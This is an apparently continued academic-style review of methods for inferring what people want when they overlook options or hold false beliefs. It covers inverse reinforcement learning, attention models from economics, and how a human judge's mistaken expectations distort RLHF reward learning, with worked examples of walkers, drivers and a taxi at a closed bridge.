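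Some participants played with help first, before the researchers had any data on them, so the computer used physics estimated from earlier participants. Each new participant's own unassisted games later gave the same estimate, which suggests that the players shared much the same bias.

The improvement shows that the estimate was useful, but not that players believed in slower physics. A player who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also seem to be playing a slower game. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested that time pressure might instead explain mistakes in the grid tasks, and this explanation seems more plausible in a fast game. Researchers could test it with a version of the game that waits for each move. Players who were only slow to react should then land safely, while those who underestimated gravity should still crash.

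Reddy and colleagues also mention that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Their method can't distinguish this from a false belief. An observer who only wants to infer rewards may not need to, since both lead to the same plans. The distinction matters more to someone deciding how to help, because explaining gravity to a player who already understands it is unlikely to help much.

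The study didn't test whether the method can infer what a real person wants, because the researchers set every player's goal. The estimated dynamics were also simple, with only seven or eight numbers describing the physics in the continuous-movement tasks. Reddy and colleagues say estimating more would require better ways of ruling out unlikely beliefs.

### Estimating what drivers overlook

Value-guided construal is one way to rule out unlikely beliefs, because it predicts what people will leave out. Banerjee and colleagues use it to estimate a driver's habits of attention. Their drivers choose a construal at the start of a trip according to its value of representation plus a bias, which is

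H(s, C) = Σₖ λₖ · nₖ(s, C)

where nₖ is the number of visible objects of type k in construal C, such as ice patches or traffic cones. A negative λ for ice means that the driver tends to overlook it. The observer looks for the biases that make the driver's actions most likely, using the earlier sum over construals but with known rewards:

P(actions | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) · ∏ₜ π_C(aₜ | sₜ)

Here s₁ is the state at the start of the trip.

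Suppose a street has one ice patch, and noticing it is worth 5 to the driver after subtracting mental effort. A driver with no bias notices the patch 99.3% of the time, and a driver with a bias of −10 notices it 0.7% of the time. If drivers go over the patch on 90% of trips when they haven't noticed it and on 5% when they have, the biased driver is about 16 times as likely to go over it. Trips on other streets add evidence, because the driver chooses a new construal for each one.

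Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. They generated five trips by each driver on each of 25 small grid streets and estimated all three biases together. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true values, but those for parked cars were much less accurate.

This is because hitting a parked car loses so many points. Suppose a driver who overlooks a particular car is certain to hit it. The driver would take a 100-point penalty and miss the 100 points for reaching the goal, so noticing the car is worth about 200 points. Drivers with biases of −10 and −50 will both notice it practically every time, so the observer can't tell them apart. Hitting a cone loses only 10 points, so even a moderate bias against noticing cones affects how people drive.

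An observer therefore learns least about the biases that could do the most harm. This matters little on streets like the ones observed, where those biases rarely affect what people do, but it could matter where noticing a car takes much more effort, such as at a crowded junction at night.

### Whether different rewards could explain the same driving

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a reward function could predict a driver's behavior as well as a model of what the driver overlooks. They generated 100 trips by a driver with a bias of −10 for ice and 10 for cones. They gave a standard IRL observer the true rewards and let it add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones. The observer could also adjust the discount factor, how often the driver acted completely at random, and β.

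Even the best combination didn't reproduce the driver's behavior. The real driver drove over two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver drove over the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The model with attentional biases fitted the trips much better.

Banerjee and colleagues chose this street to show that ordinary IRL can fail, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary IRL fails. They also limited the observer to a few kinds of bonus. A reward for taking exactly the observed actions would have fitted better, but it wouldn't have helped predict what the driver would do on another street.

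### From grid streets to recorded traffic

Banerjee and colleagues next used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings of real traffic. They picked scenes where the driver had to interact closely with other vehicles, for example when merging onto a highway. A neural network trained in a simulator drove the studied driver's car, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. To simulate the driver overlooking a vehicle, they hid that vehicle from the network.

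This avoids training a new driver for every construal. Checking every combination of vehicles would still take too long, so the researchers considered only construals that contained a single vehicle. In a scene with 15 vehicles, the driver noticed one and ignored the other 14. The biases concerned how far a vehicle was from straight ahead, how much its direction of travel differed from the driver's, and whether it was approaching.

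The researchers simulated 215 drivers, each making 80 nine-second trips (12 minutes of driving). The method recovered all three biases reliably, and more data per driver brought little further improvement.

These results show that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic, but they don't show that it would recover the biases of real drivers, because Banerjee and colleagues generated all the driving with the same model they used to interpret it. The observer knew the rewards, the list of possible biases and that each driver kept one construal for the whole trip. A real driver might change construal mid-trip, for example after noticing a car halfway through a turn, or have a bias that isn't on the list.

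Ordinary IRL already works on a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on it improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%. So an observer can often be useful without estimating anyone's blind spots. But no amount of ordinary trip data would show whether people don't take a shortcut because they dislike it or don't know about it.

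### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Researchers have tried to estimate an animal's rewards together with its assumptions about how the world works. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers both from a foraging animal's behavior by treating the animal as acting optimally on its assumptions, which may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to smooth movements and uncertain perception.

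Kwon and colleagues used a task in which an animal tries to catch a firefly in virtual reality. The firefly flashes at a random place, and the animal has to steer there from memory, judging its own speed from the movement of the ground. An observer can see where the animal goes but not what it perceives. They trained one neural network to do the task well under any combination of rewards, physics and perceptual noise in a chosen family, then searched for the combination that made the observed movements most likely. With 500 attempts by a simulated animal, the estimates closely matched the true values.

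This method succeeds where Reddy and colleagues found joint estimation too hard, probably because the observer knows so much in advance. Kwon and colleagues specify the form of the rewards and the physics, leaving only the parameters unknown. The simulated animal's model of the world also belonged to the family of models that the observer searched. If an animal had overlooked an obstacle, its model would be outside that family, and the method could fit its route only by adjusting the wrong parameters.

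Some evidence from animals comes from *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015). The researchers trained two monkeys to move a cursor to targets through a brain-computer interface. They chose how brain activity moved the cursor, so they knew the true dynamics exactly. They also knew the target and recorded tens of neurons.

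Golub and colleagues then estimated each monkey's internal model of how its brain activity moved the cursor. According to these estimates, about 65% of the error in the cursor's movements came from the difference between this model and the true dynamics. The monkeys were aiming much more accurately than the cursor's path suggested. The result held on trials that hadn't been used for the estimates, so it isn't just a product of fitting a flexible model. This is good evidence that apparently random errors can come from a consistent false model. But the cursor's path alone would not have revealed the model, because many different patterns of brain activity produce the same movement.

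### People who know the world but plan too little

Another kind of inverse model describes people who have an accurate picture of the world but stop planning too soon. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, a person searches for a route up to a randomly chosen limit, follows the most promising partial plan and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal and current plan, extends each plan as the person moves, and discards guesses that no longer match the person's actions. This takes less computation than working out the best action in every possible state for each goal.

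One study tested an observer that guesses a player's goal from their actions. In the first puzzle, three gems sit behind locked doors and each key works only once, so a player who uses a key too early can put the gem they want out of reach. Three quarters of the way through a simulated attempt, the observer's best guess was right 74% of the time. For 150 attempts by five real people, it was right 79% of the time. In a second puzzle, where the same people spelled one of five words with blocks, it was right 73% of the time. Unlike most of the other studies, this one inferred something about real people from their behavior, although the observer was given the short list of possible goals.

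*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) adds mistaken goals and mistaken actions to this model. Someone building a tower of blocks to spell "pear" might briefly aim for "paer", or might drop a block in the wrong place. The person's behavior gives some indication of which kind of mistake they made. Someone who takes one step out of the house before going back for their keys may have slipped in carrying out their plan, while someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first probably left the keys out of their plan.

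In one of their puzzles, a player used up a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then couldn't open the second. As soon as the first door opened, people watching inferred that the player wanted the red gem. A noisy-rational observer's inferences shifted toward the yellow gem, because it was the only one the player could still reach. Across all 16 gem puzzles, the full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87. When the mistakes were only slips, however, simple noise models matched people slightly better. These experiments measured agreement with human observers on mistakes the researchers had designed.

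Limited search and simplified models can be hard to tell apart. In the gem puzzles, the simulated player knows about the doors but judges which routes look promising using a rough distance estimate that ignores the doors. One could also describe this as planning partly on a simplified model without doors.

### People who learn as they go

All these methods assume that a person's beliefs, or at least their way of planning, stay the same. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who learn from experience and found that they sometimes reveal more about what they want than people who don't learn.

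In the simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and another to a banana. If each action leads to either fruit half the time, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer one action, so an observer learns nothing about which fruit they like. But someone still learning what the actions do will tend to repeat an action that gave them an apple if they like apples and switch if they don't, so the observer can infer their preference.

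Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer is wrong about whether the person is learning. On a small grid with 25 possible rewards, the observer starts with a 4% probability for the true one. After 181 attempts, observers who treated a learner as fixed, or a fixed person as a learner, had barely improved on this. An observer who knew that the person was learning but was somewhat wrong about how they learned usually did much better.

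These simulated people learned how good each action was rather than building a map. Even so, the result supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. It also suggests that early attempts are worth keeping if the observer has a reasonable model of how people learn.

### Which tests would tell the explanations apart

More records of the same walks usually won't separate these explanations, but changing the situation can. Suppose four walkers go to Y almost every day. The first values X at 5 and Y at 6. The other three value X at 10. The second walker has the old habit of treating the buildings as solid, with a penalty of 5 for changing that picture and 1 for keeping the passage in mind. The third is certain that there is no way through. The fourth knows about the passage but looks only two steps ahead. The table shows where each would usually go after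 one change to the street.

| Why the walker goes to Y | A sign goes up at the passage | X becomes worth twice as much | The door of X moves one step closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Y | Y | X | Y |
| Leaves out the passage from habit | X | X | Y |
| Is certain there is no way through | X | Y | Y |
| Looks only two steps ahead | Y | Y | X |

No two rows are the same, so the three changes together would identify the explanation if it is one of these four. No single change is enough. Raising the stakes, for example, brings both the walker who prefers Y and the walker with the old habit to X. A sign permanently changes what a walker knows, so the observer should leave the sign until last. And a walker who is certain there is no way through may start looking for one if X becomes good enough.

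The best changes to make depend on what the observer is unsure about. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an observer who first watches an expert one or more times in each available environment to get a rough idea of the rewards. The observer then picks the environments that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. An observer could choose streets in a similar way to learn what a walker overlooks, but would have to account for uncertainty about the walker's beliefs too.

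Tasks with known goals are especially informative if they take several steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who is good enough at a wide range of such tasks must have an accurate model of the world, and that an observer can extract it from their choices. The observer offers goals of the form "achieve this or achieve that" and sees which one the person pursues. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the observer's estimate of P is at most

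√( 2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ is the person's maximum failure rate compared with a perfect planner. For a result that happens half the time and a person who never does worse than a perfect planner, the maximum error is about 0.71 with two-step goals and 0.1 with 51-step goals. If the person is only good at goals that they can achieve with their very next action, the observer can't learn anything about their model this way.

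The theorem applies to people whose models are accurate, so an observer can't use it to recover a false one. But it means that someone who reliably completes long errands all over the neighborhood can't have overlooked much of it. If this person still goes to Y, the observer has good reason to think they prefer it.

Observers can collect evidence other than actions. Gaze can show that the walker looked at the passage, though people notice things they haven't looked at directly. The observer could also ask the walker afterward to sketch the street, which would be a version of the memory tests in the maze experiments. The walkers who prefer Y or look only two steps ahead would probably draw the passage, and the other two probably wouldn't. An open question such as "How could you get to X from here?" would be more direct, but it may make the walker think of a passage they hadn't had in mind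 on the way to Y, so it is better to ask for the sketch first.

None of the studies of internal dynamics or attentional biases has combined these tests to infer both what real people want and what they leave out. A natural next experiment would use the notched mazes, where people do overlook shortcuts. Researchers could let participants choose between goals they privately value differently, estimate their values and construals from their routes, and check the estimates against a memory test and their choices in an open maze.

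## What happens when ignorance is wrongly assumed or wrongly denied

Before running any tests, an observer has to guess whether the walker knows about the passage. The observer may assume the walker knows about it when they don't, or assume the walker is ignorant of it when they know about it and simply prefer Y.

Suppose the two preferences are equally likely. A walker who is aware of the passage goes to their preferred café 95% of the time, and an unaware one always goes to Y. Let u be the observer's initial probability that the walker is unaware. After n visits to Y in a row, Bayes' rule gives

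P(prefers X) = [u + (1 − u) · 0.05ⁿ] / [2u + (1 − u) · (0.05ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ)]

| Initial probability that the walker is unaware | Prefers X, after one visit to Y | Prefers X, after ten visits to Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1 in 6 trillion |
| 50% | 35% | 38% |
| 90% | 48% | 48% |

An observer who is sure that the walker knows about the passage grows more confident with every visit that the walker prefers Y. If the observer instead starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the walker knows, the last nine of ten visits barely change the observer's belief about that preference. An aware walker who prefers Y would occasionally slip and go to X, so an unbroken run of visits to Y makes it more likely that the walker is unaware (77% after ten visits, up from 67% after one). This moves the observer's belief about the preference back toward the initial even odds.

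Repeated observation doesn't correct either error. Even a later visit to X is hard to interpret unless the observer knows when the walker learned about the passage.

### Telling the walker about the passage

The observer can learn more by telling the walker about the passage. After seeing one visit to Y, the observer who started at 50% puts the chance that the walker prefers X at 35%. Once the walker knows about the passage, that chance rises to about 91% if they go to X and falls to about 3% if they go to Y again.

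An observer who was certain that the walker knew has no reason to tell them, and so would miss this chance to find out.

The calculation assumes that the message changes what the walker knows but not what they like. Economists need similar assumptions to separate the products that shoppers notice from the ones they prefer. According to *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, their models usually rely on extra data about which products people considered or on a factor that affects only attention or only preference. Such assumptions are often questionable. Advertising, for example, may make people like a product more as well as tell them it exists. A sign promising the best coffee in town could also change what the walker likes, so the observer should say only that the passage leads to a café.

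People also find things out for themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people whose average losses from bad choices shrink toward zero, and people whose choices gradually settle into the softmax rule. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences from such learners, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A walker who never thinks to look for a way through the buildings is neither kind of learner.

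### Three reasons for leaving out the passage

The walker may be unaware of the passage because nobody told them about it, because it wasn't worth keeping in mind, or because they are used to treating buildings as solid. The visit to Y looks the same in all three cases, but in each it implies something different about what the walker wants.

Suppose the observer knows that Y is worth 6 and considers four equally likely possibilities: the walker prefers Y, or X is worth 7, 10 or 20 to them. The other figures are the same as in the earlier example, where keeping the passage in mind carried a penalty of 1 and α was 1. The table shows the probabilities after one visit to Y.

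| Why the observer thinks the walker left out the passage | Prefers Y | X worth 7 | X worth 10 | X worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never informed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Not worth the attention | 53% | 36% | 10% | 0.01% |

If the walker is a newcomer who would love X, the observer in the second row is badly wrong. This observer is about 90% sure that the walker either prefers Y or likes X only slightly better, and so mistakes a lack of information for near-indifference. If the observer also assumes that the walker decides anew each day what to keep in mind, then after ten visits the observer is 98% sure that the walker prefers Y.

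The omission is much weaker evidence than the second row suggests when the person has an old habit, because the habit can keep even a valuable passage out of mind.

The reasons also affect what happens after someone mentions the passage. A newcomer learns about it and can use it from then on. A walker who knew about the passage but didn't think it worth remembering may go to X that day and be back at Y by the end of the week. If X is worth 7 to them, they will leave the passage out of their planning on 68% of later days. Their choice right after the reminder shows which café they like better, and their later choices show whether the difference is worth the effort of remembering the passage.

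Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, make a similar distinction for consumers who lose money by not using available information. Frictions include search costs, switching costs and rational inattention. Mental gaps are wrong beliefs about how the world works, or failures to think of relevant facts. A walker who finds the passage not worth remembering faces a friction, and one who believes the buildings are solid has a mental gap. A habit could be a friction if changing it takes effort, or a mental gap if the walker never thinks of the passage.

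Handel and Schwartzstein found that most highly cited papers in this area assume one mechanism or lump several together. They argue that this matters less for policies that steer people strongly toward better options, such as defaults, than for policies that try to remove a particular obstacle. A guide can take the walker to X knowing only that the walker would prefer it, but a city deciding whether to put up a sign needs to know why the walker missed the passage.

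### When ignorance explains too much

An observer who assumes ignorance too readily will barely revise their initial opinion. If the observer is initially 90% sure that the walker would prefer X and 90% sure that the walker doesn't know about the passage, they will still be 89% sure of the preference for X after one visit to Y, and also after ten. The walker may know about the passage and like the coffee at Y, but the observer will keep directing them to X.

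Telling the walker about the passage would limit the error. If the walker then goes to Y, the probability that they prefer X falls to 30%, and after a second informed visit to 2%. But the observer could explain these visits away too, by supposing that the walker wasn't listening or doesn't know that X has changed its beans. An observer who can always find another missing fact can overrule any choice. To prevent this, the observer should decide in advance what the walker needs to know for their choice to count.

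Temptation can also explain a choice that might otherwise be put down to ignorance or preference. Evans and colleagues model people who may have false beliefs and may also give in to temptation. They represent temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value steeply over short delays. Such a person might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

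In one example, Alice is walking toward a vegetarian café when she passes a donut store and goes in, although another branch of the store was closer to where she started. If she didn't know the closer branch was open, she probably wanted a donut all along. If she did know, she may have been heading for the café and given in to temptation on the way. In that case she values the café more, and an observer who wrongly assumes she didn't know about the closer branch will conclude that she prefers the donut.

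Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the person knew the town and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They rated explanations based on temptation highest. In another, 71 participants had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, as they did in the formal model. People seem willing to assume ignorance unless evidence rules it out, and that evidence is often missing.

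A false belief can also make behavior more informative. On another of these routes, Beth goes the long way to the vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. If she thought the shop was open, her detour suggests that she wanted noodles. The detour couldn't reveal that preference if she didn't know about the shop.

### Which wrong assumption does more harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only bag they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller bag concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

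In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, simulated people showed a robot a path through a grid containing lava and a goal. Each person chose the best path from their own list of options, and the robot interpreted this choice using a different list. Regret is the reward the robot lost by using that list instead of the person's, so it is negative when the wrong list happens to help.

| Did the person consider the best option? | Error in the robot's list | Average regret |
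|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't consider | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

An observer who wrongly assumes that someone considered an option can still infer their preferences correctly by luck. If a newcomer chooses Y without considering X, an observer who assumes they considered both will infer that they prefer Y to X, and some newcomers would.

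The first two averages are exact opposites because swapping the two lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. A walker who prefers X doesn't meet the first condition, because they would choose X if they had it in mind.

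Regret was highest when the robot's list of the options a person had considered both added and left out options. In one example, the person considered only two long paths through lava and picked the slightly better one. The robot didn't know about the rejected path and assumed that the person had considered several shorter paths with less lava. The person's choice was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that they liked lava and long walks, when they disliked both.

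Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a long list is less likely to leave out something the person considered. This is reasonable for a robot that knows little about the person's options, but it doesn't help when a walker has overlooked the passage, because the mistake then is adding X to the list. An observer can do better by giving each list a probability, like the observer who starts at 50% and the joint observer in the notched mazes.

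These averages come from only 24 runs per type of error, and a few very large losses account for much of the last average. The median regret was zero for every type, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The lists were also random, but in one further test Freedman and colleagues gave the person a more realistic bias by having them consider only paths that ended at the goal. The best path avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected this path, so it learned a very inaccurate reward.

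A robot can tell that its list is wrong if a person does something that isn't on it. The observer watching the walker can't detect an error this way, because everyone's list includes Y.

### Inferring attention from choices

Economists have a method for working out what people noticed without asking them. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, consider a person who chooses the best option among those they pay attention to. Without some limit on what the person might have ignored, any preference would fit any behavior, so Masatlioglu and colleagues add one condition. If Γ(S) is the set of options that the person notices when S is available, then

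Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Removing an option that a person hasn't noticed doesn't change what they notice. This is true whether they don't know the option exists or have sensibly decided to ignore it. In the second case, this is because they could already have considered a different set of options if it had been worthwhile.

Suppose removing an option that a person did not choose changes their choice. They must have noticed the removed option, so they prefer their original choice to it.

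Masatlioglu and colleagues illustrate this with a supermarket that sells four products, which we can call tuna, pasta, beans and rice. A shopper likes them in that order but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. Rice and beans go there whenever they are in stock. Rice and pasta come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and tuna goes in the first aisle only if space is left.

| In stock | In the first aisle | What the shopper buys |
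|---|---|---|
| Tuna, pasta, beans, rice | Beans, rice | Beans |
| Tuna, pasta, beans | Pasta, beans | Pasta |
| Tuna, pasta | Tuna, pasta | Tuna |
| Pasta, rice | Rice | Rice |

When the rice sells out, the shopper switches from beans to pasta. They must have noticed the rice, so they prefer beans to rice. When the beans sell out too, the shopper switches from pasta to tuna, so by the same reasoning they prefer pasta to beans. They therefore prefer pasta to rice, although they never buy pasta when rice is in stock. An observer can work this out without knowing how the supermarket arranges its aisles.

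The method works only if removing an option changes what the person chooses. The walker with two cafés never provides this evidence, because closing X makes no difference to someone who goes to Y, whether they prefer Y or have never heard of X. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that when choices are perfectly consistent, an observer can't tell whether the person considers everything or notices only what they choose.

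They also accept that inattention may partly reflect what a person wants, and that someone who knows how the inattention arises could take that into account. For the walker who finds the passage not worth remembering, the effort of remembering it is a real reason to go to Y, one that the newcomer doesn't have.

### Which choices should count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to assess what is good for people without guessing at hidden preferences. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They set aside what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation, such as how the options are presented, that may affect behavior but shouldn't affect an outsider's judgment of what is good for the person. If a person's choices between two options conflict under different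 conditions, the approach leaves those options unranked.

Suppose the walker goes to X when there is a sign at the passage and to Y when there isn't. If we treat the sign as an ancillary condition, neither café ranks above the other. If the walker goes to Y with or without the sign, Y ranks above X, and an observer who believes X has better coffee has no grounds for overruling the walker.

The supermarket example shows the risk of this approach. The shopper never buys pasta when rice is available, so the rule ranks rice above pasta, even though the shopper prefers pasta. Bernheim and Rangel allow for excluding choices that don't deserve to count, for example because the person was confused or manipulated, but someone must judge which choices those are. A person who chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment may have weak self-control, or may have failed to appreciate the reward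 beforehand. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, we can't tell which from the choices alone.

Their definitions treat the newcomer differently from the other two walkers. A person's options are those available according to the objective information they have. If a newcomer has no information that the passage leads to a café, X isn't one of their options, and their going to Y isn't evidence of how they compare it with X. A walker who knows about the passage but doesn't think of it does have X as an option, so their visit to Y counts as evidence unless there is a reason to delete it.

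### Whether there is a preference to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to economists' attempts to work out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. They argue that these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose consistent preferences they could uncover by removing the effects of inattention and other flaws. Nobody has explained what kind of reasoning would give this inner agent consistent preferences.

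"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. It then introduces SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If SuperReasoner concluded that fruit was better, he could resist the cake. But careful thought may not settle the matter, and then it wouldn't be irrational for him to take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. Joe may therefore have no fixed preference for perfect reasoning to reveal.

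Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. For example, people who buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff presumably want to pay less. Mistakes are harder to identify in an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had to choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned one wanted $7.12 to sell it, and neither figure is obviously the right one.

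The walker's case partly resembles both examples. A walker who believes there is no way through the buildings is mistaken about a fact, and an observer can correct that mistake without knowing the walker's taste in coffee. But the walker may still have no settled preference between the cafés.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy these preferences.

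In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. They could be the preferences a person ought to have, given everything they care about. But what a person cares about may be too vague to determine those preferences. Someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near nature may pick the small one after a bad journey and the large one after seeing pictures of a forest. Even if rationality requires this person to settle on a preference, it doesn't determine which one. Until they do, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them by their own standards. Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel's approach avoids this problem because it can leave options unranked.

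Inferring a reward function runs into the same difficulty, because a reward function gives each café a definite number. An observer may put a 50% chance on a preference for X because they don't know what the walker prefers, or because the walker has no settled preference. A walker without one might go to whichever café somebody mentioned last. After hearing about the passage, the walker would go to X, and the observer would raise the probability that the walker prefers X from 35% to 91%.

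The observer could guard against this by mentioning X on some days and Y on others. If the walker follows the latest suggestion and goes to each café five times in ten days, the odds don't change. But a walker who knows about the passage and picks their favorite 95% of the time would split their visits evenly only about six times in 100,000, whichever café they preferred. When both hypotheses fit this badly, the observer should doubt the assumption that the walker has a fixed preference.

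## How a judge's simplified model affects comparisons and ratings

People reveal what they want by how they act and by how they judge what others do, and many AI systems learn from such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate examples of a system's behavior. An observer infers a reward function from their answers, and the system then learns to maximize that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variant of it.

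A judge has to work out what the behavior they see will lead to, even though they aren't planning a route themselves. A clip usually ends before the task does and may leave out part of what happened, so the judge fills in the rest from their own model of the world.

### The Bradley–Terry rule

Most methods for learning from comparisons use a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a judge prefers clip A to clip B is

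P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [G(A) − G(B)]))

where G is the total reward in a clip. This is the softmax rule with two options, and it makes comparisons one of the kinds of feedback that reward-rational choice covers.

G normally counts only the reward earned within the clip, so the rule assumes that the judge knows everything that happened in the clip and ignores whatever comes after it. If both assumptions hold, the observer can work out the difference between two clips' totals from how often the judge prefers one to the other. With enough comparisons, the observer learns the total for every clip, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behavior is best.

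### A closed bridge

Suppose a judge compares two three-minute clips of a taxi on its way to a station. The judge wants the passenger to arrive as soon as possible, so each minute on the road has a reward of −1. In clip A the taxi drives down Bridge Street toward a bridge, and in clip B it takes the ring road. The bridge is closed, but the judge believes it is open.

| | Clip A: Bridge Street | Clip B: ring road |
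|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Minutes left, according to the judge | 4 | 10 |
| Minutes left in fact | 16 | 10 |
| Total for the trip, according to the judge | −7 | −13 |
| Total for the trip in fact | −19 | −13 |

Clip A is worse by 6, because the taxi will have to drive back and take the ring road anyway. The judge thinks it is better by 6 and so, with a β of 0.5, prefers it 95% of the time.

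Under the standard rule, only rewards within the clips can explain this preference, so the observer infers that clip A is worth 6 more than clip B. If other comparisons have already shown that a minute on the ring road is worth −1, the three minutes on Bridge Street must be worth 3 in total, or 1 each. A taxi trained on this reward would drive up and down Bridge Street forever instead of going to the station.

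*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 211 people. Participants first formed an understanding of how movement worked in a grid world, which written instructions then changed. Their beliefs about the grid affected their feedback when they compared routes, corrected routes and decided when to switch the agent off.

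### Separating what the judge wants from what the judge expects

One response is to assume that judges score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. This score, called the advantage, takes the future into account, but the observer has to know which future the judge expects. An observer who knows that the bridge is closed, and assumes that the judge knows too, will conclude that something valuable is at the end of Bridge Street.

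Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make this point with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right, close to the treasure. They propose a different score for a clip:

score = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_end)

The sum is the reward within the clip, and V(s_end) is the judge's estimate of the reward that will follow from the state where the clip ends, which may be wrong. The observer estimates r and V together. In the taxi example, the judge's V is −4 at the end of clip A and −10 at the end of clip B. This difference explains the preference for A, so r needs no bonus for Bridge Street.

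It takes a comparison with another clip to tell whether the difference of 6 belongs in r or in V. Suppose that in clip C the taxi drives down Bridge Street for three minutes, turns around before the bridge, drives back and then takes the ring road for three minutes. It ends up in the same place as in clip B, so V cancels out. The judge prefers B 95% of the time because C wastes six minutes. If Bridge Street were worth 1 a minute, the judge would prefer C 95% of the time.

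Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V fit all of a judge's preferences between clips, then r is a correct reward function, even if the judge's beliefs are false. Their two main assumptions are that some reward function describes the judge's preferences between complete futures, and that the judge imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and dynamics. They also assume that the state in which a clip ends doesn't affect how often the judge expects each state to occur in the long run.

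This finding is consistent with the case of the hotel guest, whose button presses could mean either that they like warmth or that they misunderstand the switch. A judge sees results as well as actions. If the guest compares a clip of a warm hour with a clip of a cool one, their choice can show which they like, even if they mix up the two halves of the switch. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may therefore require weaker assumptions for judges than for people who act.

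The method was tested on two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the judges' expectations about the future carried more weight, and faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same place.

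The simulated judges followed the model exactly, but real judges may not. Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three scores recovers the right reward if a judge scores actions by their advantage under false beliefs. The assumption that V stays the same is also doubtful for people who plan on construals, because a judge may forget the closure while watching clip A and remember it while watching another clip that shows the barrier.

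### Ratings from people who misunderstand a robot

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) studies ratings instead of comparisons. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. A user who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, even though avoiding it was right.

Their method assumes that the judge works out the best policy for the robot, using their own reward function and their own beliefs about what the robot's actions do. The judge then rates the robot by how closely it follows that policy:

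rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

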